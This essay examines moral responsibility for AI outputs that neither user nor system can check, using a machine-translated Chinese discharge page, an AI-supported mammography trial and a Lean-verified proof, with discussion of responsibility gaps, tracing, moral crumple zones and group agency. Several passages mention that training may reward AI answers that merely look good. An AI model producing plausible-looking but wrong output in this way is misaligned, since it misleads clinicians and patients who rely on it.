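The newer version became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the full results for the old one came out. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them. This would show how a new version scores known cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to the scores. The way radiologists use the AI may also change, since Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of its safety could lead people to rely on it too much. A translation program's record from 2019 or even 2024 may be weak evidence about the version a physician uses today.

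Selection can make a poor system look good. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a translation program on 50 sentences, and each version makes a harmful error in 8% of sentences overall. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is an 82% chance that at least one version will make no more than one harmful error in the test. The company could then truthfully report a test error rate of 2% or less for that version. The Swedish researchers guarded against selection by having software randomly assign each woman to a group after her mammogram. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read.

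A physician who rewords the English until the backtranslation looks right has, perhaps without meaning to, selected a translation for passing that test, so error rates measured on translations that nobody reworded no longer apply. Clinical advice from language models may have a similar problem if training has rewarded answers that merely look good. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators against requiring complementarity by law, because developers would then optimise for that one measure and might neglect other things that make a human-AI pair reliable.

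### Checking the proof instead of the prover

A mechanical checker can sometimes check the particular output, which a record can't do. Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released with only a four-page note (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Five days later, the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians could still accept it, regardless of Claude's record in mathematics.

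People still have to trust the checkers, and they do so partly because of the checkers' own record. But a false proof would have had to pass every checker the Lean and Mathlib communities used, including some that outsiders wrote in different programming languages.

None of these checkers can establish that the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because natural numbers can't be negative. A mathematician who overlooks this could state the wrong theorem, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it. Experts had already examined the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, but someone has to examine the formal version of a new theorem.

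Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that some mathematicians now use Lean to establish that a theorem is theirs before they write a readable proof. One held back a result because Lean hadn't verified it yet.

For discharge instructions, software could do a small part of the same job by comparing the numbers and drug names in the two texts. It might catch a dose that had changed from 5 milligrams to 500. But it wouldn't detect that "hold" had become "keep taking", because nobody has written formal rules that define a faithful translation.

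### Asking someone who can judge

If no machine can check the output, a competent third person might be able to. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) proposes a way to organise such checks in research done with AI. *Verification debt* is the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a result. An unchecked guess becomes a debt when a researcher uses it to design an experiment or support another claim, but not while everyone still treats it as a guess.

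AI makes this more urgent because it produces results faster than people can check them. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at different stages of verification, and some later had to be revised or withdrawn.

Celik and Al-Hashimi want research teams to keep a map of their claims, with the sources, assumptions and tests behind each one. The map also records whether a person or an AI contributed each item and who has checked it. Before each important step, there is a *decision gate*. If the step depends on a claim that the researcher isn't qualified to judge, the team can't proceed until someone who is qualified has reviewed it. If a claim later turns out to be wrong, the map shows which conclusions to reconsider. Agreement among several AI systems doesn't count as independent evidence if they rely on the same sources or on each other's outputs.

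In the hospital, this would mean holding back the Chinese page until someone who reads Chinese approves it, as US rules already require for critical texts. The reviewer could also make mistakes, as some professional translators did in the study by Martos and colleagues. But unlike a record, a reviewer can explain what is wrong with the seizure sentence and correct it.

The proposal also allows an accountable person to open the gate by explicitly accepting the remaining debt. A research team can often wait for a reviewer, but a physician may have no translator available and a patient who has to go home that night. The physician could record that the page was unchecked and hand it over anyway. The record would show who made the decision, but it wouldn't make the translation any safer.

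The proposal is untested. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest comparing teams that use the map with teams that use AI in the ordinary way, and measuring how many serious errors each finds and how long the map takes. They also warn that a polished diagram could make a weak argument look stronger, and that a recorded check might have been superficial.

### The person harmed in one case

Suppose a woman in the AI-supported group gets an all-clear and finds a cancerous lump a year later. Only one radiologist read her mammogram because its risk score was 9. She asks why the tumour was missed. Telling her that this kind of screening detects 80.5% of cancers does not answer her question, because that figure would be the same whatever her mammogram looked like. She might also say, perhaps correctly, that a second radiologist would have seen the tumour.

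The best reply is that the record was meant to show why the clinic was justified in screening her this way, not to explain the error. Before the reading, nobody could know whether she would be one of the women whose cancer only a second radiologist would find or one whose cancer would be found only with the AI's help. The trial gave good reason to think that her overall chances were at least as good with the AI, so without knowing which group she was in, she would have had reason to choose it herself. The older method wouldn't have given her certainty either, since two radiologists without AI missed about a quarter of cancers.

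This reply works only if the figures apply to women like her. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a good average can hide poor results for a particular group. The Swedish researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so they can't rule this out for ethnic groups.

The clinic must also have considered anything it knew about her in particular. A good record is a reason to accept an output, but evidence about the individual case can outweigh it. In the interim analysis, radiologists recalled 440 women with scores from 1 to 9, and 114 of those recalls were based on symptoms the women had reported. If she had mentioned a lump and the radiologist had ignored it because of her score, the trial's results wouldn't justify the all-clear.

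She can still ask someone to look at her case. A radiologist who re-examines the old mammogram may find the tumour on it. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in about 20% to 30% of interval cancers. In many of the other cases, there may have been little or nothing to see.

The emergency physician could offer the patient with epilepsy a much weaker justification. A bilingual reader could explain afterwards what went wrong in the seizure sentence. But the physician couldn't say how likely such an error had been unless the hospital had tested its current program on similar Chinese sentences. The physician could say only that the patient needed instructions that day and that nothing better was available.

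## What must a person know to be responsible for such an output?

The emergency physician's defence is that nothing better was available that day. Whether that defence is good depends on how much the physician had to know about the Chinese page before handing it over.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, meaning that a person deserves praise or blame for an act. The *control condition* is that the person acted freely enough. The *epistemic condition* is that they knew enough about what they were doing and what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him, unless the mistake was itself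 his fault.

John would be to blame only if he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong and the harm that might follow. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he could do something else.

The physician normally meets the control condition, since nobody forces them to print the page. They know that they are giving a patient a machine translation and that a wrong drug could cause a seizure, but they don't know that this page says "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Philosophers disagree about whether this ignorance excuses the physician. Some think a person must foresee exactly the kind of harm that occurs, while others think it is enough to foresee that someone might get hurt. A physician who has heard of translation errors meets the looser standard but probably not the strict one.

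A person can meet the epistemic condition, also called the "knowledge condition", without strictly knowing what they are doing. In an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman puts what he believes is arsenic in his wife's tea. It is arsenic, and she dies. But he bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so he had no good grounds for his belief and didn't strictly know what he was doing. He is as much to blame as if he had known. Likewise, a physician who strongly suspected that a sentence was dangerous couldn't excuse themselves by saying they had been unable to verify it.

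### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody meets the conditions. He starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary devices. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, because you knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Learning machines, he argues, upset this arrangement:

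1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Programmers once wrote a machine's behaviour line by line. With methods such as neural networks, they no longer know exactly what they have made and can't inspect it for errors.
3. A machine that adapts to its surroundings takes part of its behaviour from them, and its makers can't predict what it will meet.
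4. Such a machine has to go on learning while people use it, so it will make mistakes along the way.
5. Human experts often can't supervise it, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
6. Doing without these machines isn't an acceptable option for most people, because simpler programs that someone could verify can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that these machines will do some harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

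One of Matthias's examples is close to the physician's case. A program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. When a healthy person receives a cancer diagnosis, the designers can reply that they made the safer choice, and nobody at the clinic could have corrected the program. A specialist could check every diagnosis, but Matthias points out that a clinic with such a specialist wouldn't need the program. This is less true of translation, because a bilingual colleague can usually check a translated page faster than they could translate it.

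The argument applies to the hospital even if its translation program never learns from patients, because it is enough that the physician cannot supervise the program. The last premise is more doubtful, because hospitals can employ human translators. The first premise also doesn't specify what a person must control. Several people controlled the decision to use the program, even though nobody controlled which Chinese word it chose for "bridge".

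Matthias wouldn't accept a good test record as an answer. He writes that knowing 97% of elevators run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. He seems right about responsibility for the error itself. But the record is relevant to whether people were justified in using the elevator, and most replies to Matthias concern decisions of that kind.

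### Tracing responsibility back

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame the driver for choosing to drink. Philosophers call this *tracing*. Someone who doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility when the harm occurs can still be responsible for it if they are responsible for getting into that state. The same applies to ignorance. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, he may be to blame for his ignorance and therefore for Mary's injury.

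Tracing moves the physician's responsibility from the Chinese sentence to the decision to rely on the program. The physician couldn't see the error, but could have asked earlier how well the program translates medication instructions, or booked an interpreter that morning. The managers who bought the program and decided how many interpreters to employ made their decisions even earlier.

Those earlier decisions have to meet the epistemic condition too. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2011) discusses Manuel Vargas's objection that many apparently good examples of tracing fail the condition on closer inspection. Timpe replies that a better understanding of the condition makes the problem much less serious.

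Other philosophers argue that this difficulty leads to a regress. Suppose John threw the booklet away without realising that it mattered. He is then to blame only if that ignorance was also his fault, which requires a still earlier mistake, and so on. The regress stops only at something John did while fully aware that it was wrong. People rarely do wrong with such awareness, so on this view most blame for harm done in ignorance would be unjustified.

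Most philosophers think something must be wrong with this argument, but they disagree about what. FitzPatrick argues that laziness or overconfidence can make someone's ignorance blameworthy if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. Levy objects that people who don't see these traits as faults have no reason, from their own point of view, to correct them. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy thinks the argument rests on too narrow an idea of control.

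A reply by Guerrero is more useful for outputs that nobody in the pair can check. He argues that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if the uncertainty isn't their fault. John didn't know that he was missing anything, but a physician who can't read Chinese does. If the physician also knows that translation programs make dangerous errors, and hands over the page without looking for an interpreter, they are knowingly taking a risk and can be to blame for it even if they made no earlier mistake.

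The regress still matters for a physician who sincerely believes that translation programs no longer make such errors. Whether the physician is to blame for that belief depends partly on where it came from. If the hospital's training course taught it, much of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the course.

### Control over the whole system

Another reply to Matthias is to design systems so that people keep enough control to be responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed this idea for autonomous weapons and extended it to other machines. They argue that having a person present isn't enough, because that person may only press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

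The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. One way to test for tracking is therefore to ask whether the output would have been different if the relevant facts had been different.

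The translation of "hold" the kidney medicine as "keep taking" it fails this test. A clinician who wanted the patient to keep taking the medicine would have got much the same Chinese, so the translation didn't depend on what the clinician wanted.

The *tracing* condition builds on the idea behind the drunk driver. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone meaning harm. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen in a hospital if the software company knew that its program mishandled medical abbreviations but the physician who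 felt responsible for the page didn't.

They also discuss pilots, who must find out before a flight whether the plane's automatic systems will let them do their duty. A pilot who skips this check and later can't prevent a collision may be responsible for it. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and responsibility may move to them if they failed in their own work. Designers have a duty to make the pilot's check possible. By analogy, a translation company should publish error rates for each language and kind of text, and a physician should look at them before relying on the program.

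A hospital could fully meet the tracing condition, with well-trained staff who accept their responsibility, and still send the seizure sentence home with a patient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system tracks perfectly and that people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. Their conditions can therefore show that people responsibly control the use of a program, but not that anyone could have caught a particular error.

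### Trusting people whose work we cannot check

People normally rely on things they can't check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places analysed it, measuring 300,000 events to find the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. If it was irresponsible for them to rely on one another, then most modern science is done irresponsibly.

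Hardwig argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has that evidence. For example, one physicist trusts a colleague's measurement because the colleague was trained to make it and did the work. This chain of trust can have many links, but it must end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig leaves open whether each author then knows the result "vicariously" or only the group does. *Epistemic Dependence and Collective Scientific Knowledge* takes the second view, holding that knowledge is collective when scientists depend on one another strongly enough.

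Several things support this trust. Experts have carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and other experts can test their arguments, which tends to expose bias and bad faith. A lay person can't test the arguments but may reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig suggests that scientists react to fraud with horror partly because it reminds them how much of their own work relies on results they haven't checked.

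A translation program supplies little of this. A physicist who asks where a number came from can have a colleague describe the measurement, but when the physician asks the program to explain its Chinese wording, the reply is more text from the same source. No one who reads both languages has compared the two versions of the seizure sentence, so the chain doesn't end with a person who has checked it. The program even has something like a stake in the answer if training has rewarded outputs that merely look good.

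The program may still have a good test record, but trusting it for that reason is more like trusting a thermometer than a co-author. Some AI outputs are also better supported than the physics paper. For example, anyone with a suitable computer can run the software that checks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a sceptic doesn't have to rely on another person's measurements.

The physician can't check a human interpreter's Chinese either, and professional translators also make dangerous errors. But an interpreter understands both texts. They can ask what "bridge" means before writing anything down, and can explain their choice of words afterwards.

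### Responsibility for the content and for the release

When an interpreter translates, the interpreter is responsible for the Chinese wording, and the physician is responsible for the medical advice and for the decision to give the patient the page. When a program replaces the interpreter, the physician's responsibilities stay the same, but nobody is responsible for the wording.

Responsibility for an output's *content* differs from responsibility for its *release*. Someone is responsible for the content if others can rightly ask them why the output says what it does and whether it is correct, and for the release if others can rightly ask them why they let it reach a person who would act on it.

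Answering for an output's content and answering for its release require different knowledge. To answer for the content, a person has to understand it. To answer for the release, they have to know what the output is for, how badly it could go wrong, how often similar outputs have been found to go wrong, who could check it and what would happen without it. A physician can know all of this without being able to read Chinese. An output that the pair can't check therefore undermines responsibility for its content much more than responsibility for its release.

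Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the physician also has to answer for harm that follows from a careful release. In his view, people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, though it may be as short as "I did my best, but I failed".

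Other philosophers disagree. Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement, and the accident did not. But handing over a translation does reflect the physician's judgement, so the physician must answer for it on either view. The views differ only on whether the physician must also answer for harm they took every reasonable step to prevent.

### Three versions of the physician's choice

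Suppose the page contains the seizure sentence, and the patient follows it and has another seizure. The physician can't read Chinese but knows that translation programs sometimes make dangerous errors. Legal rules aside, who is answerable and who is to blame depend on the circumstances.

**An interpreter is available.** They could check the Chinese page within twenty minutes, but the physician is busy and doesn't ask. The physician is answerable for releasing the page and also to blame. They didn't know that the sentence was wrong, but they knew that they couldn't tell and had an easy way to find out. They would have been equally at fault if the translation had been correct, although there would have been no harm to blame them for. If they had asked and the interpreter had carelessly missed the error, the interpreter would be answerable and to blame for that check.

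Suppose the patient must start a new drug tonight, and the physician can't reach anyone who reads Chinese before morning. Guerrero's argument relies on a principle of restraint when an act might do harm, but here withholding the page might also do harm, so the physician has to compare the risks. If an imperfect page is clearly safer than none, they should hand it over after doing what they can, such as simplifying the English, reading a backtranslation and telling the patient that nobody has checked the page. They are then answerable for handing it over, but not to blame.

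Kiener also takes from the legal philosopher John Gardner the idea that when we can't fully do what we had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Here the physician's next best thing would be to telephone the patient with an interpreter as soon as one arrives. A physician who forgot about the page overnight could be to blame for forgetting, even though handing it over was right.

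The hospital has to answer for the lack of an interpreter. If many of its patients speak Chinese and its managers have ignored repeated complaints, responsibility traces back to the managers, who are to blame. If a snowstorm kept the interpreter at home, perhaps nobody is to blame.

An interpreter could come in an hour, but hospital managers require staff to discharge patients within thirty minutes. The difficulty now lies mainly in the control condition, because the physician knows what ought to happen but is under pressure not to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known case in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, because he created the choice.

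The managers are similarly answerable for the rule, and they are to blame if they knew, or should have known, that it would send patients home with unchecked translations. The physician is still answerable for the release, but their share of the blame depends on what would have happened if they had refused. If Jim had refused, the other prisoners would have been killed. If the physician risked only a reprimand, they should have kept the patient for the hour, or at least protested. If another patient urgently needed the bed, they have a much better excuse.

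### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people may not distinguish these cases so carefully. The patient got the page from the physician and may never learn who set the discharge rule or chose the software. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a person in the physician's position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

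One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, but the reactor was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored trouble with the plant's filters. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots reacted wrongly. Press reports similarly concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

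Elish claims only that the blame didn't match the operators' control, not that they made no mistakes. Operators aren't always blamed, either. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault.

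Like the Therac-25 technicians, the physician cannot see the error. But the physician knows that an error is possible, as the technicians did not, and chooses to go ahead. That makes it easy to blame the physician for everything, including the Chinese wording. Separating responsibility for the content from responsibility for releasing it limits the blame to what the physician could have done better.

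A contrasting worry is that nobody will accept responsibility. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) calls a judgement *unowned* when AI has shaped it, people act on it and nobody is prepared to answer for the consequences. For example, a scientist reviewing a colleague's paper might submit objections that a language model wrote and that the scientist cannot defend. Ye argues that rules about disclosing AI use do not address this problem, because a reviewer who used AI only to polish the wording may understand every objection. Ye recommends that institutions instead set checkpoints at which someone must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections.

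This is a good rule for reviewers, who should be able to understand the paper and can decline the job if they don't. It works less well when neither member of the pair could understand the output. If a hospital made physicians who can't read Chinese sign every Chinese page as correct, the signature would identify someone to blame without making any page safer, which is how a moral crumple zone arises. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying that they do. Even if they can, the physicians still couldn't check the pages they sign.

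Ye and Elish are easier to reconcile if the checkpoint concerns the decision to release the output. A physician can honestly sign a statement that the patient needs instructions tonight, that nobody has checked the translation and that waiting is riskier than using it, and can explain and defend that judgement. But the person who signs must have the power to refuse. When managers forbid delay, they should sign instead. Ye's proposal allows this, since an institution as well as a person can stand behind a judgement.

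### Does the gap exist?

Whether this leaves a responsibility gap depends partly on the definition. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories assign and how much our firm intuitions demand. The gap could therefore close because we find that more people are responsible than we thought, or because we decide that our intuitions demand too much.

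Kiener takes the first route and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. After a fatal accident with a self-driving vehicle, he would consider the roles of the software engineers, the testers, the people who checked regulatory compliance, the designers of the display and the user. He thinks the real difficulty is how to deal with so many answerable people in practice. His argument is convincing about answerability, but it doesn't show that any of these people is to blame, because his kind of answerability doesn't require fault.

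Others question the problem itself. Champagne (2025) reports that Tigard denies that responsibility gaps exist, while Königs accepts that they do but doesn't find them troubling. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to any new technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) describes the present concept as defective and proposes two narrower ones, one about knowledge and the other about control.

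The physician's case suggests that the answer depends on the kind of responsibility. Whoever decided to hand over the page can answer for releasing it, but nobody can give the reasons behind the Chinese wording, which leaves a gap in answerability for the content. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a snowstorm keeps the interpreter at home and everyone does their best. But accidents without fault happened long before AI, and Matthias himself notes that society usually shares their cost, such as through insurance.

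A gap in responsibility for content is more troubling when someone could have avoided it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* cites philosophers who see a reason against introducing a technology if it can do harm for which nobody can be responsible, though other reasons may outweigh it. A hospital with no Chinese interpreter at night may have good reason to use the program anyway. But if a hospital dismisses its interpreters because the program is cheaper, it removes the people who could have answered for the wording, and its managers must answer for that decision.

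## Can the human-AI pair itself be responsible?

If neither the physician nor the translation program can be responsible for the Chinese wording alone, perhaps they can be responsible for it together. People already hold companies and governments responsible for things that no single employee or minister did. A person and an AI system might be responsible as a group in the same way.

In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List (2021) takes this example from Philip Pettit in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, and argues that treating the company itself as a responsible agent might have closed this gap in responsibility.

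### What makes a group an agent

In List and Pettit's account, an agent has beliefs, has goals, and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A hospital can meet them too, because it aims to treat patients, has procedures for forming a view of a drug or a supplier, and has staff who carry out its decisions.

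Acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike share an aim and coordinate what they do, but List thinks each of them remains a separate agent. A group is an agent only if we can't explain what it does without treating it as having its own beliefs and goals. Economists treat firms this way, but nobody needs to do so to explain what the pedestrians on a street do.

A group can even reach a judgement that all its members reject. Suppose three managers are deciding whether their hospital should buy a translation program. The policy is to buy it if it is accurate enough, staff need it at night and the hospital can afford it. The managers vote on each question, and the majority's answer becomes the hospital's.

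| | Accurate enough? | Needed at night? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each manager thinks the program fails one condition, but every condition gets two votes out of three, so the hospital buys it. If the managers had voted directly on the purchase, they would have rejected it unanimously, and the hospital would have broken its own policy. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. List cites mathematical results showing that the problem is general. A group can't be sure of staying consistent across connected questions if its answer to each one always depends only on what its members think about that question.

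Suppose the program then harms a patient. Each manager answered honestly and reasonably, and none of them thought the hospital should buy it. The decision came from how the hospital combined their votes, so a patient who asks why it bought the program needs an answer from the hospital.

The managers are still partly responsible, because any of them could have compared the votes and objected. According to List, members are responsible for a group's act only if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. Whoever wrote the voting policy may therefore be responsible too. But their shares of responsibility may still add up to less than we would assign to one person who had done the same thing.

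A group needs more than agency to be responsible. List requires that it be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, have the information needed for those judgements or reasonable access to it, and control what it chooses. Many organisations have ethics committees and compliance departments to meet the first requirement. Outsiders can challenge such an organisation's conduct with moral reasons and expect reasons in return.

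### When some of the members are AI systems

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox asks what happens when AI agents take over some of an organisation's jobs, such as those of engineers and quality inspectors at Boeing.

Most people don't think a dog that dirties the carpet is guilty of anything, because it can't grasp moral matters. Many philosophers think the same of present AI systems. A company can grasp moral matters through its people. They can recognise that it has cut too many corners, and the company can respond by hiring more experienced safety inspectors. Replacing some of the employees with AI agents wouldn't automatically remove this ability, because the remaining people could still supply it.

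But Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could have applied its moral understanding to that act. A mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate part in bringing the act about.

A hospital could have AI agents write, translate and send all its discharge instructions, with its remaining human staff dealing only with billing. The staff would know that endangering patients is wrong, but they would never see the instructions and couldn't stop them from going out. If nobody else had any say over the instructions, the hospital might be no more culpable for a dangerous instruction than the AI agents are.

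Storrs-Fox did not settle exactly which roles people must fill, leaving that for later work. The agenda of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) lists a talk by Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy. List's three roles suggest a partial answer to the question about roles, although he uses them to decide when members share responsibility for what their group does. Someone who carries out an act can usually stop it if they see a moral objection. Someone who authorises a whole class of acts can attach conditions, such as requiring an interpreter for drug instructions. A designer can only anticipate the kinds of cases that will come up, and may have left by the time one arises.

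Storrs-Fox uses Britain's infected blood scandal to explain why blaming only the individuals in a group might not be enough. The National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many people made mistakes, but some contributed little, worked under pressure or understood only part of what was happening. Each person's culpability might be very small, in which case only the group would be fully culpable for the harm.

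Storrs-Fox argues that the human members of a mixed group don't normally form a smaller group agent that could be blamed instead. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, aren't usually an agent of their own, because they have no goals or actions apart from the company's. This would still be true if AI agents took over all the right-handed employees' jobs, leaving the left-handed employees as the only humans. The mixed group may therefore be the only group agent to hold responsible.

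### The physician and the program as a group

The case for treating the physician and the translation program as a group agent is weak. The physician wants the patient to recover, while the program only translates text. They have no standing procedure for forming a joint judgement or settling a disagreement. They work together for a few minutes, and then another physician uses the same program for another patient. List suggests that systems with limited autonomy may be better regarded as advanced tools. On that view, the physician and the program don't form a group, just as a physician and a thermometer don't.

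We can explain everything that happened by what the physician believed and wanted and by a fault in the program, without adding a third agent. One could object that the pair divides up a judgement, much as the managers did. A page is safe to hand over only if the medical advice is sound and the Chinese means the same thing. The physician settles the first point and the program in effect supplies the second, so neither has judged both. But a policy turned the managers' answers into a decision none of them favoured, whereas here the physician alone concludes that the page is good enough and hands it over.

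Storrs-Fox's point about left-handed employees also counts against the pair being responsible. The physician and the program work together only because the hospital employs one and bought the other. Apart from the hospital, they share no more of a purpose than its left-handed employees do.

Some pairs have a stronger claim to being responsible themselves. Suppose a freelance translator and an AI agent have run a business together for a year. They have written rules about who decides what, a record of past decisions that they both consult, and a bank account for refunds. Customers might understand the business better by asking what it aims to do than by studying either member. But the pair would have this claim because it had become a small firm.

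Even if the physician and the program did form an agent, it would have to pass Storrs-Fox's test for culpability. The physician can apply moral judgement to the decision to release the page, by weighing the danger of an error against the danger of sending the patient home without instructions. But the physician can't apply that judgement to the wording, and knows why it matters that a patient with epilepsy takes the right drug without being able to tell which drug the Chinese text names. The program processes the Chinese but, if Storrs-Fox is right about present AI, has no moral grasp of what is at stake. The pair has no reliable way to combine the physician's moral understanding with the program's processing of the text.

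A backtranslation can sometimes alert the physician to an error, which lets the physician apply moral judgement to it. Nearly all the physicians who saw "Clonazepam-am-bridge" refused to hand over the seizure sentence. But if the backtranslation turns the Chinese for "keep taking" into "hold", it hides the error, and even a conscientious physician can't apply moral judgement to it. Whether the pair could be culpable for a sentence therefore depends partly on the error and on the aid. If an aid reveals the danger and the physician releases the page anyway, the physician is culpable for the same reason the pair would be, so blaming the pair as well adds little.

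The premise that AI members lack moral grasp may soon be false. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a moral and political philosopher who tests leading models on moral questions calls their progress so far a technical accomplishment. Answering such questions well may not amount to the grasp that Storrs-Fox has in mind. Even if it did, the verdict on the physician's pair would probably stay the same, because a program with excellent moral judgement still can't apply it to a mistranslation it hasn't noticed.

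The hospital does better on both tests. It has goals that outlast any shift, committees that form judgements and staff who act on them. It also has much better access to the missing information, since it can hire interpreters or have bilingual clinicians check a sample of its translations. Its managers decide whether to use the program and for which languages. They can make moral judgements about those policies, though not about every sentence.

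This makes the hospital a suitable candidate for blame, but it may not deserve any. A hospital that tested its program, kept interpreters for drug instructions and followed up with its patients could still send a patient home with a dangerous page without being at fault.

Storrs-Fox thinks that when an AI agent acts as a member of a group of humans and AI agents, its action is also the group's, and the group can be responsible for it. This would often be a reason to require AI agents to act only as members of such groups, as far as possible. The rule would link an AI agent's output to an organisation that can answer for it, but it would fail in the hospital where people handle only the billing, because the AI agents there would belong to a group in which nobody could apply moral judgement to what they did.

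### Sharing responsibility instead

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI's responsibility gap is one of two older problems. Either many people each contributed a little, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*, or we have to accept that a collective can itself be responsible. If the physician and the program aren't a collective agent, we are left with the problem of many hands, and several philosophers and researchers have proposed ways to share responsibility among the people who contributed.

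The most radical proposals give the AI system a share of the responsibility. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) cites Staszkiewicz and colleagues, who want humans and machines to be jointly accountable. They fear that making developers legally accountable for AI decisions would cause conflict between institutions and turn people against using AI. That may be a reason to protect developers, but it doesn't show that a machine can bear any responsibility. List makes a similar point about hurricanes. If nobody else were at fault for a hurricane's damage, blaming the hurricane would fill the gap in responsibility, but a hurricane isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible.

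List thinks that an AI system could in principle become a responsible moral agent, since nothing about electronic hardware rules it out. It would have to meet the same three requirements as a company, and he doesn't claim that any existing system does. Until one does, nobody bears whatever share of responsibility is given to the program. If the physician, the hospital and the software company each took 25% and left the rest to the program, nobody would answer to the patient for the remaining 25%.

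Bagave and colleagues propose sharing accountability among people. They treat everyone involved in healthcare AI, from those who collect the data to the clinician, as one interdependent set of actors, because a patient experiences the system as a single thing. Each organisation would remain accountable for its own product and for how it made it. They want clinicians and the AI's developers to be jointly accountable for the final treatment decision, because the developers shaped it and the clinician may not have fully controlled or understood it.

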